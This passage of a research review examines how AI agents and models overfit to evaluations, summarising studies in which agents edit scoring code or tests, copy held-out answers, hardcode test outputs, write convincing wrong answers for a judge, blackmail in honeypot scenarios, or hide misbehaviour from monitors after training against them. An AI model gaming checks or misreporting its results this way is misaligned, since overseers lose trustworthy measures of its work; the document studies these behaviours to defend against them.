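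The benefit appears much larger in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). The agent designs benchmarks meant to be difficult for other models, so lower scores are better. Detailed feedback lowered scores by 28 to 46.5 points in all six pairings of benchmark and model. Coarse feedback lowered them by up to 13.8 points on one benchmark and made almost no difference on another. The comparison without feedback was a single run in which the agent chose its own benchmark, so differences in topic or luck could explain some of these gains.

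That run also had faults that no score would reveal. Its first three drafts all received 100.0 from one model, but AI judges found that the first draft failed five quality criteria, the third failed two, and only the fourth passed them all. A leaked answer key and overly easy questions both produce perfect scores, but the agent has to fix them in different ways.

*EMHO* (2026), which improves the software around agents that navigate simulated environments, found a similar pattern. *EMHO* did best when the optimising agent could see both detailed records of earlier attempts and the history of its own changes. This was measured on the tasks used in the search, so part of the gain might not carry over to new ones. Plain-language summaries made results worse in *MoMHa*, which offers a possible explanation. When a system calls a model several times, a summary can hide which call failed, and the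 agent may then rewrite parts that already worked.

The effect of withholding feedback therefore depends on what information the agent loses. Replacing a number with one bit did little harm in the eight-task experiment, while removing the details of failures often did a lot of harm.

### A paired test of feedback

Two complete runs can diverge early for reasons unrelated to feedback, which makes their results hard to compare. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a protocol that includes a more controlled test:

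1. The researchers fix a rule for choosing a checkpoint, a saved state of the task with its files and history.
2. They start pairs of fresh agents from that checkpoint, with the same model, tools and remaining budget.
3. One agent in each pair receives truthful feedback on its actions. The other receives neutral messages that contain no useful measurements.
4. Software scores both agents' final results. The average difference between them is the effect of the feedback from that checkpoint onwards.

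Even a neutral message might change an agent's behaviour, for example by making it give up. The protocol therefore compares the neutral messages with a second kind of uninformative message, on tasks that agents can solve from the starting information alone. The difference between the two must fall within a narrow range set in advance. This check can detect a distracting message, but a message that passes could still cause problems on the main task.

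Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two real-data tasks, one about yacht design and one about radar signals. The agent had to work out how four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to rescale the data, affected a prediction method. It knew the results for two of the 16 combinations, could ask for eight more, and had to predict the remaining six. Agents that received truthful replies reached a target set by an earlier run in 9 of 30 yacht trials and 16 of 30 radar trials, while those that received neutral replies never reached it.

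The protocol still classed both results as inconclusive because they did not meet its strict criteria. The lower end of a 99% interval for the difference in success rates had to be at least 30 percentage points, but the actual lower ends were −8 and 9. The check on neutral messages also had to succeed, and it did not succeed in either case. On the yacht task, all nine pairs with a difference favoured truthful feedback, which would happen one time in 512 if feedback had no effect. Feedback almost certainly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Some of that benefit required no skill, because the software copied the true measurements into the agent's answer.

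Two simulated tasks, choosing indexes for a database and tuning a virtual catalyst, met all the requirements. In all four cases, the agents needed facts they could get only by measuring. Relying on such facts is very different from choosing a familiar training recipe, and this difference helps explain why withholding measurements did so much harm here when withholding scores did so little in the eight-task experiment.

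Ning and colleagues did not test the disclosure of audit scores, but researchers could adapt their design to test it. Both agents in a pair would work under the same gate and be told its decisions. One agent would also receive the audit score, while the other would receive a fixed message instead. The researchers would compare the final programs on the original audit, on new items from the same source and under deployment conditions. These comparisons would help them distinguish overfitting to the audit sample from overfitting to its distribution.

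Such a test would need many more runs than the Breakout experiment had. Even with 30 pairs, the interval for the yacht task was 65 percentage points wide. The test would also need several checkpoints, because harm that builds up over many rounds might not appear in a short continuation. The cost would be modest, at least for short tasks, since the 504 agent sessions in the database study cost about $61.

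## Experiments in which agents can reach the test items or the scoring code

An agent that sees only scores learns about the audit items slowly, because a score with three decimals carries about ten bits. If the agent can open a file with the answers to 2,000 yes-or-no items, it gets all 2,000 bits before it submits anything, and can copy the answers. An agent that can read the scoring code can look for outputs that score higher than they should, and one that can edit the code can make it report any score.

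High rates of cheating under these conditions are therefore poor evidence about the effect of disclosing an audit score. They do help answer the narrower question of whether agents will raise a score at the expense of the task when there is an easy way to do so. Some of the experiments also tested whether instructions, or knowing that a hidden evaluation exists, would restrain the agents.

### Protecting the data and protecting the scorer

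Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested access to the data and access to the scoring code separately. Their agents edited programs that train models to assess credit risk, recognise photographs or judge sentiment. The researchers first ran a scripted attack that tried both to alter the scorer and to use held-out data in training, with 120 attempts per condition for each of two language models:

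| Protection | Altering the scorer | Using held-out data in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | always worked | always worked |
| Scoring with a clean copy of the code | never worked | always worked |
| Blocking test files during training | always worked | never worked |
| Both protections | never worked | never worked |

A developer who protects only the test items or only the scoring code leaves the other open. When the models wrote their own edits, they changed the scoring code in half of the runs and never read test data during training. That rate may not apply to stronger agents, because the models were small and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt to tamper, even though some edits could have been mistakes.

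### Visible, read-only and hidden tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of test access. The researchers changed the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In one version, a test could pass only if the same call returned two different results. The agents were told to follow the description, so any agent whose program passed the tests had broken that instruction.

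In the main set-up, agents could read and edit the tests, although the instructions prohibited editing. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the contradictory tasks based on bugs in real software projects. On a variant in which a single expected answer was wrong, it passed 76%.

When Zhong and colleagues then hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the unaltered tasks. When they made the tests read-only instead, the agents performed as well as usual and could no longer cheat by editing them. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by changing the tests. Other models wrote programs that recognised a particular test and treated it specially, which read-only access did not prevent.

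The rate is near zero for hidden tests mostly because the agents had little opportunity to cheat. An agent that cannot see a faulty test cannot know which wrong answer would pass, so it would fail even if it were willing to cheat. The comparison shows that hiding test items prevents this kind of cheating, but not whether it also changes the agents' goal.

Another result from the same benchmark is closer to score disclosure. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. However, the agents got more attempts as well as feedback, and they could read the tests throughout.

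METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 often exploited the scoring of research tasks. On one task, the agent had to speed up a training script while producing nearly the same model as before. It knew how the scorer compared the two models and had access to the original, so it could submit a copy without doing any training. METR found cheating in almost every run. An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found it in all ten runs of the same task. In every version of the replication, the agent knew the scorer's rules, so there is no comparison with a hidden scorer.

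Newer models still cheat in evaluations. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Safety Institute found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. These figures don't compare agents that could see the scorer with agents that couldn't.

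### Copying answers to raise a public score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, had agents improve machine-learning programs on 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. Each task had training data, a public evaluation set with its answers in the agent's workspace, and a private set that the agent could not see. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

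Chen and colleagues define exploitation as using the public answers as a shortcut to a higher public score, instead of improving the model in a way that carries over to the private set. A run counts as exploitative if this happens in at least one round. One AI model screened every round and another, GPT-5.4, checked the suspicious ones. In a sample of rounds, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human reviewers 92% of the time, and most of its errors were missed cases, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

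They ran 13 agents three times on each task, which makes 1,326 runs. Twelve agents exploited at least once, and every task had at least one exploitative run. The total was 403 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits its other figures better. The separate rates for the GPT and Claude models imply about 388 exploitative runs, which leaves about 15 for four other models that rarely exploited.)

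GPT models exploited the evaluation in 61.0% of runs, mostly by copying the answers into their predictions. Claude models did so in 27.3% of runs, more often by training on the answers, which is less direct. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00 on a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents.

These agents were clearly pursuing the public score, much like Bertran and colleagues' agents, which had validation data and were told to maximise the validation result. But Chen and colleagues always left the public answers in the workspace. They did not test agents that received the same scores without the answers, so they could not measure how much of the behaviour depended on access to the answers.

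They did vary the user's tone, using four of the strongest agents on three of the tasks, with one run for each pairing:

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5, out of 12 | Average round of first exploitation | Private-set rank, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 3 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Medium pressure | 7 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| High pressure (the default) | 9 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
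| Hostile, with swearing | 5 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

If the tone made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between low and high pressure would arise about 4% of the time. This is moderately good evidence that pressure makes exploitation happen earlier. The drop from nine runs to five with a hostile user could easily be due to chance. The main experiment used high pressure, so its 30% rate may not apply to an unattended loop that reports scores neutrally.

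### Instructions against exploiting

In the same small experiment, an explicit rule against exploiting greatly reduced exploitation. All 12 runs with the default instructions were exploitative. When the instructions described the public set as a held-out test set, for evaluation and not for training or tuning, the number fell to nine, which could be chance. When they forbade using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, it fell to one. In one run with this rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the answers, reread the rule and dropped the idea.

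In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found that a warning had a much weaker effect. They gave seven agents small prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the public score but did not work on a held-out set. AI judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of all runs. Half of the runs had an additional validity rule warning against leaks and overlaps between training and test data. The rate was 60.2% without this rule and 54.0% with it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

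The two studies may disagree less than these figures suggest. The *BAITBENCH* workspace also contained the test answers, but the basic instructions already forbade using them, much like the strict rule in the study by Chen and colleagues. Two of the three tasks had a shortcut that did not require the test answers. Some training records came from the same source as the test records or were near-copies of them, so an agent could look up the right value in data it was allowed to use. The judges found reward hacking in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs on these two tasks.

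The third task was pure noise, so agents could score well only by using the public answers or adapting to the public score over many attempts. The rate on this task was 16.3%. Agents often read the forbidden answers to compare candidate models, but the judges counted a run only if the submitted program depended on the leak or had a false gain. A direct ban on using the answers seems to stop most agents from submitting copied ones, while a general warning seems to do little to stop them from using patterns in the data that happen to raise the score. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and only Chen and colleagues included a demanding user.

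The 57.1% figure also covers more than deliberate cheating, because the judges' definition of reward hacking included ordinary optimisation that ended up exploiting a flaw in the data. But for six of the seven agents, another AI judge found signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs where both original judges had found reward hacking.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents cheated in *ImpossibleBench*, though much more on some tasks than on others. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests reduced its cheating from 92% under the loosest wording to 1%. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with strict instructions, compared with 66% with looser ones. Giving agents a way to end the task and ask for a human worked better there, reducing the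 rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In the replication of METR's result, telling o3 that it could not copy the original model made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number of runs in which it cheated from ten out of ten to three. Instructions are easy to add and often help, but their effect varies too much for a developer to rely on them when the agent can access the answers.

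### Whether stronger agents exploit more

Chen and colleagues found that agents with better private scores exploited more often. The rank correlation between private score and how often an agent exploited was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly. The study covered only 13 models from four families, so the correlation may partly reflect how particular companies train their models. The three Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely exploited, and they are also older than most of the others. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more as well, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

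Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *SpecBench*. Their agents built 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers, from a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones, so they had a larger gap between their visible and hidden scores.

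That gap does not measure exploitation, although Zhao and colleagues call it the reward hacking gap. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had written separate pieces of code that each passed their own test but could not work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies reward hacking in model training, likewise cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to establish reward hacking. The two trends can both hold, because a weak agent may have a large gap when it cannot build the whole program, and a strong agent may have one when it copies the answers.

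In one of the rare deliberate exploits, an agent working on a compiler wrote a program that stored the expected results for the visible tests. The program passed 97% of those tests and failed every hidden one. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software kept the fake compiler because it had the higher visible score.

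Zhao and colleagues also made the visible tests more like the hidden ones by adding tests that combined several features. The agents could then practise on the kind of item the audit used without seeing the audit's own items. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. This kind of disclosure can be useful when an agent can fix a problem but hasn't been told about it. It is much safer than revealing the audit's own tests, which an agent could memorise.

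### What agents do when they know about a hidden evaluation

In their main instructions, Chen and colleagues told every agent that a hidden evaluator would also score a private set and that the agent would not see that score. This gave the agents a reason to avoid shortcuts that wouldn't carry over to the private set, but agents still used exploits in 403 runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of its runs.

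The main experiment had no version without the notice, so the notice may still have had some effect. In a smaller preliminary study that did not mention private data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited in all ten runs. But that study used a single simple task, so its rate is not directly comparable with the main experiment's.

The Quran-recitation study by Askarbekuly and colleagues had a more encouraging result. In its first part, where the failure reports printed the correct verses, Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, compared with 2 for an empty program. When the last Claude run stopped, after 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, with errors between 0.026 and 0.044. Codex gained the rest of its lead in later experiments, partly by writing special cases for individual recordings.

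In the second part, the researchers told the agents about a held-out test set and stopped printing the answers. These were the average errors over three runs, with lower numbers being better:

| Agent | Training recordings | Hidden test | Gap | Gap without missed rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Codex | 0.020 | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.065 |
| Antigravity | 0.106 | 0.292 | 0.186 | 0.019 |
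| Cursor | 0.343 | 0.273 | −0.069 | −0.069 |

Codex's average gap was more than four times Claude's, but almost all of the difference came from one recording. The test set included only two recordings that were not recitation, and an agent's program lost 0.5 for failing to reject one of them. One Codex run and one Antigravity run made this mistake. Without it, Codex had a slightly larger gap than Claude but a lower test error (0.085 compared with 0.121). A collaborator ran Antigravity and Cursor later with different hardware and settings, so the results for those two agents are exploratory.

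None of the 12 final programs contained memorised answers. In their conclusion, Askarbekuly and colleagues credit this to the paragraph that told the agents about the test set. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that this paragraph should account for only part of the effect. Removing the answers from the failure reports would have made memorisation much harder even if the agents had known nothing about the test set.

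The notice also didn't stop Codex from heavily optimising the score it could see. In two of its three runs, it ran 20 or more experiments and reduced the training error to about 0.008, roughly a tenth of its test error. The extra optimisation did not visibly worsen the test error, but the last part of the reduction in training error did not carry over to the test set.

The two studies suggest that removing the answers matters more than announcing a hidden evaluation. Both announced one, but exploitation was common when Chen and colleagues left the answers in the workspace, whereas memorisation disappeared when Askarbekuly and colleagues took them out of the reports. This conclusion is tentative because the studies also differed in their tasks, models and user pressure. As the most valuable follow-up to their work, Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies only whether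 the agents know about the test set.

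## What happens when an evaluation is used as a training signal

An evaluation can shape a model that never reads a score, a decision or a test item. The developer can use the results to update the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), choose which saved version to keep, or plan the next training run. In all three cases, the developer could truthfully report that the model had never seen its scores.

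### How much information each route carries

Updating the weights carries by far the most information, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a rough way to count it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. A small run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each therefore supplies up to 320,000 bits, and the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied up to 5.3 million. Supervised training, in which a model imitates written answers, can supply far more per example because the model learns from every word of the answer.

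| Route | What the evaluation determines | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | which attempts to make more likely | up to 1 bit per attempt |
| Choice of checkpoint | which of eight saved versions survives | up to 3 bits per choice |
| Developer's next run | what people change | about 10 bits per three-decimal score, and far more if they read the failures |

If all 320,000 bits came from an audit of 2,000 items, the counting bound would guarantee nothing about the final audit score. If the audit were used only once, to choose among eight checkpoints, the guarantee would be almost as strong as for a fresh audit.

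However, the number of bits only limits how much a model can learn about particular items, not how much its behaviour can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers in a language model, a change that fits in 26 bytes (208 bits). The model's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 76% to 91%. The paper also reports a starting score of 88.2% for the same model in other researchers' tests, so much of the gain may come from adapting to a prompt or an answer format. Even so, a change too small to store many answers had a large effect on the score.

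### Training a model to satisfy a judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on one evaluation and checked it with another that stayed hidden. The training used self-play, in which the same model writes answers and judges them. Each round had three steps:

1. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions.
2. The same model scored each answer without seeing the correct one.
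3. Software paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question, and updated the weights to make the accepted ones more likely.

The hidden evaluation, which Zhou calls an anchor, checked the model's final answers on 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or influenced training.

The judge–truth gap is p − a, where p is the share of answers the judge accepts and a is the share that are correct. These were the averages over three runs:

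| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correct answers | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap, points | 50.7 | 73.5 |

The judge was already far too lenient before training began, and self-play widened the gap between its acceptance rate and the model's accuracy by about 23 points. In longer, five-round runs, the judge kept accepting about 90% of answers while accuracy stayed roughly flat. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. Judges from other model families also accepted more of these wrong answers than before, so the model was not just exploiting a quirk of its own judge.

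Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem first. Because the judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so low accuracy left it a lot of room to grow. When the model could reason at length, it got 83.6% right before self-play, and the gap afterwards was only 8.6 points. The effect also varied between runs. With Google's Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs and did not rise significantly in the other two.

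This experiment shows what an undisclosed audit can detect. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have concluded that the model had improved greatly. But Zhou never disclosed the anchor's results to the model, so the experiment doesn't show what disclosure would have done.

In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with a reward for matching the correct answer on the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely moved. Training on a signal is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when the signal is hard to satisfy without doing the task. Zhou also repaired the judge by making it write down its own answer before using the model's. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only instructed it to solve the problem itself before scoring. When used as a training reward,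 a version of the judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented the false gains but did not make the model more accurate.

### Training on cases like the test

An evaluation can also influence training through people who know what it contains. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after an evaluation revealed serious misbehaviour in the company's Claude 4 models. The evaluation puts the model in fictional situations, called honeypots, where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

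The obvious remedy was to train on similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate these responses. In other versions, they instructed the model to think about ethics while it wrote the responses, then removed the instruction before training. A further dataset contained no such temptations. In that one, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot:

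| Added training data | Size, tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored about the same on the honeypots but differed on a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour, where the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, training on prompts very similar to the evaluation did not improve results on the separate assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

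The gains from training on situations similar to the audit's reflected overfitting to the audit's distribution, so a fresh set of similar honeypots would probably not have revealed the problem. The developers' knowledge of what kind of situation the audit used was enough to cause this overfitting, even though the model didn't see its scores or train on the audit's own situations.

The comparison doesn't prove that the advice data worked better because it was further from the test. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added data. Part of the advantage on the separate assessment may therefore come from better responses. The researchers also used the honeypot results to compare many datasets, so the 1% for the advice data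 is a selected result, which makes the separate assessment better evidence.

Other training that looked nothing like the test also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports their caution, since document training in that study did not protect models from the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to reward hack.

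A model may also keep a fault that the standard test no longer triggers. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave more widely, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its misbehaviour on the standard test fell almost to zero, but it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

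### Validating against a test and training against it

Matt MacDermott argued in a 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, that a developer with a test for misalignment should use it to reject finished models and never to train them. In his example, the developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce an aligned one. The test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones.

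Suppose the developer trains 100 AIs without using the test. Ten are aligned and nine of those pass. Ninety are misaligned and nine of those pass too. If the developer keeps trying random ideas until an AI passes, that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer penalises failing the test during training, and a misaligned AI needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that change, so nearly every AI passes, and one that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. This has happened in some experiments on training against monitors, where a model continued to misbehave but hid it from the monitor.

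MacDermott compares using an evaluation as a training signal to offering a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate a sentence, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if you put the sentence on a poster, the first to succeed may just have looked up the translation.

The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the general rule. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

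odds that a passing AI is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned AIs / pass rate of misaligned AIs)

In MacDermott's example, 10% of AIs are aligned, and aligned AIs are nine times as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training on the test may make both kinds equally likely to pass, which would make the test useless. But if the same training raised the share of aligned AIs to 60%, an AI that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is better than 50%. The decision to train on a test therefore depends on whether training improves the model more than it damages the test. The results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training on honeypot-like situations mostly damaged the test.

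MacDermott's 50% also depends on each idea having an independent chance of success. One reader objected that the ideas would probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that none of them works, and otherwise 20% work. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying will eventually get an AI that passes even if no idea works, so the chance that the passing AI is aligned falls to about 35%. If either all the ideas work or none do, that chance falls to 10%, the same as with training against the test. A developer can reduce this risk by treating each failure as evidence against the remaining ideas and stopping after too many failures.

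Zhou found a similar effect from selection alone, without training. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and software picked one that the model's own judge accepted, if there was one. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the judge's pass rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. On problems the model couldn't solve, the extra attempts probably gave it more chances to produce a wrong program that the judge accepted.

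### From one choice to many

Choosing a checkpoint is a mild form of selection. Suppose a developer saves eight versions of a model during training, tests them on an audit of 2,000 items and keeps the best. If all eight have a true accuracy of 80%, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Versions from the same run tend to fail the same items, so the actual error would usually be smaller. The worst-case ceiling on the error rises from 3.0 points for a single fixed model to 3.8 for the best of eight.

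Measured effects of this kind are usually small. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared checkpoints chosen on test data with those chosen on validation data, for a model that detects harmful text. Across six tasks, choosing on test data raised the test score by at most 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by less than 0.01 on five of them.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how several kinds of selection affected reported AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on 2,047 tabular datasets. Using test data to decide when to stop training raised the score by 0.008 on average. Compared with an honestly scored configuration picked at random, picking the best of five model configurations by test score raised it by 0.022, and the best of ten by 0.040. Some of that gain is real because some configurations are better than others. Picking the best of ten random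 seeds, which comes closer to measuring pure luck, inflated the score by 0.056 with 1,000 rows of data but by only 0.005 with 10,000.

The main objection to treating validation as safe is that developers rarely stop after one choice. They reject a model, change something and train again. If a developer does this for ten runs and learns only which of eight checkpoints won each time, the choices carry up to 30 bits of information, and the ceiling for the 2,000-item audit rises to 7.8 points. A developer who reads all 80 scores to three decimals gets about 800 bits, which raises the ceiling to 37 points. These are worst cases, but repeated choices remove most of the protection of a single choice.

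MacDermott concedes that real validation works this way. Developers use earlier results to choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. He expects overfitting to remain much less of a problem than with direct training, because people still find good models largely by trial and error.

That is less reassuring when people study the failures and design a remedy for them, as happened with the Claude models. The honeypot evaluation first served as a check on Claude 4. Anthropic then built training data that resembled it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such data, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on it. The two models also differ in other ways. Each step was a reasonable response to a test result, but together they turned a validation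 test into a training target.

Developers can also learn from repeated rejection. The reply to MacDermott recommends using some training runs to find out which ideas are bad, because this improves every later attempt. But the test then becomes part of development, so the developer needs another one for the final check. Anthropic's separate assessment served as such a check, although it too will lose its independence if the company keeps using the results to choose training methods.

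Developers may also tune models towards tests of ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises for a benchmark without training on its items, from "benchleaking", in which the items enter the training data. The researchers tested two recent models on 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Optimising for the benchmark would explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The comparison did not include a model whose developers had never used the benchmark, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

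## What competitions and public benchmarks record

Long before AI agents could run experiments, people in machine-learning contests were using scores on hidden data to improve models in much the same way. An entrant submits a model's predictions, reads the score, changes the model and submits again, sometimes for months. The archives of these contests are the longest record of optimisation under score disclosure. Because the entrants could see their scores, the archives can show how far they overfitted, but not how the same people would have done without the scores.

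### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle, the most widely used contest platform, divides its test data into a public part and a private part. Entrants receive all the items shuffled together and without answers, so they shouldn't know which part an item belongs to, and they submit predictions for all of them. During the contest, Kaggle publishes scores on the public part as a leaderboard. It withholds scores on the private part until the end, then uses them to decide the winner. The public part is therefore an audit with full score disclosure, and the private part is a blind set, usually from the same source.

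Roelofs and colleagues used this design in 2019 to measure overfitting in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy and checked whether private scores levelled off while public scores kept rising.

In 33 of the 34 contests, private accuracy rose with public accuracy. In 29 contests, the two differed by less than two points on average, and each was higher about equally often. One contest, on recognising spoken commands, had 24,263 submissions and a public part of only 3,171 recordings. With that many random guesses against coin-flip labels, a single attacker using the majority-vote attack would have recovered almost 99% of the answers. In the real contest, the top tenth of submissions scored about a point higher on the private part than on the public part. Of the four largest contests, only the one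 on insurance purchases had public scores that noticeably overstated the top submissions' accuracy, by about a point.

A stricter test by Roelofs and colleagues found more large gaps than chance predicts in three of the four largest contests. For each submission, they calculated how often randomly dividing its mistakes between the two parts of the test set would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first attempts, which is the order adaptive overfitting would produce. But the test counts gaps in both directions, and with 200,000 test items it can detect differences too small to matter.

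Five contests had much larger average gaps, and the appendix to Roelofs and colleagues' paper gives a likely cause for most of them:

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Split was not random |
| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Split by person, with only seven people |
| Review sentiment, light version | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
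| ML Month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Text or non-text | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

Roelofs and colleagues set these contests aside as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Luck in the split could also explain some of the gaps. With 209 items in each part and accuracy around 80%, one part can easily be four points harder than the other, and every entrant's scores will then show the same gap. Still, a developer who audits an agent on 200 items is in a situation more like these five contests than the other 29. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

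Rankings are less stable than scores because many entrants finish close together. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of the platform's data, explains that the public leaderboard shows each entrant's highest public score, so a place at the top is partly luck. *MS MARCO* (2021), which examined a benchmark for search engines, found that the top entry on the public queries would be expected to rank third or fourth on private ones. The private set had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so that fall could easily be noise.

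These results come from human entrants. *MLE-bench* (2024), which grades AI agents on past Kaggle contests, compares them with the private leaderboard because its designers found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public one. Newer experiments with agents have mixed results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran agents on Kaggle tasks for 72 hours. The agents saw a score for every program, and their test results kept improving, much as the human results would suggest. Chen and colleagues tested agents on adapted Kaggle tasks, and the agents exploited the public answers in 30% of runs. Unlike Kaggle entrants, however, these agents had the answers in their workspace.

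### New test sets for old benchmarks

Academic benchmarks often disclose the test data as well as the scores. Researchers have had the labelled test images of CIFAR-10 and validation images of ImageNet for years, and many have tuned their models on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether a decade of this reuse had made the reported progress illusory. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

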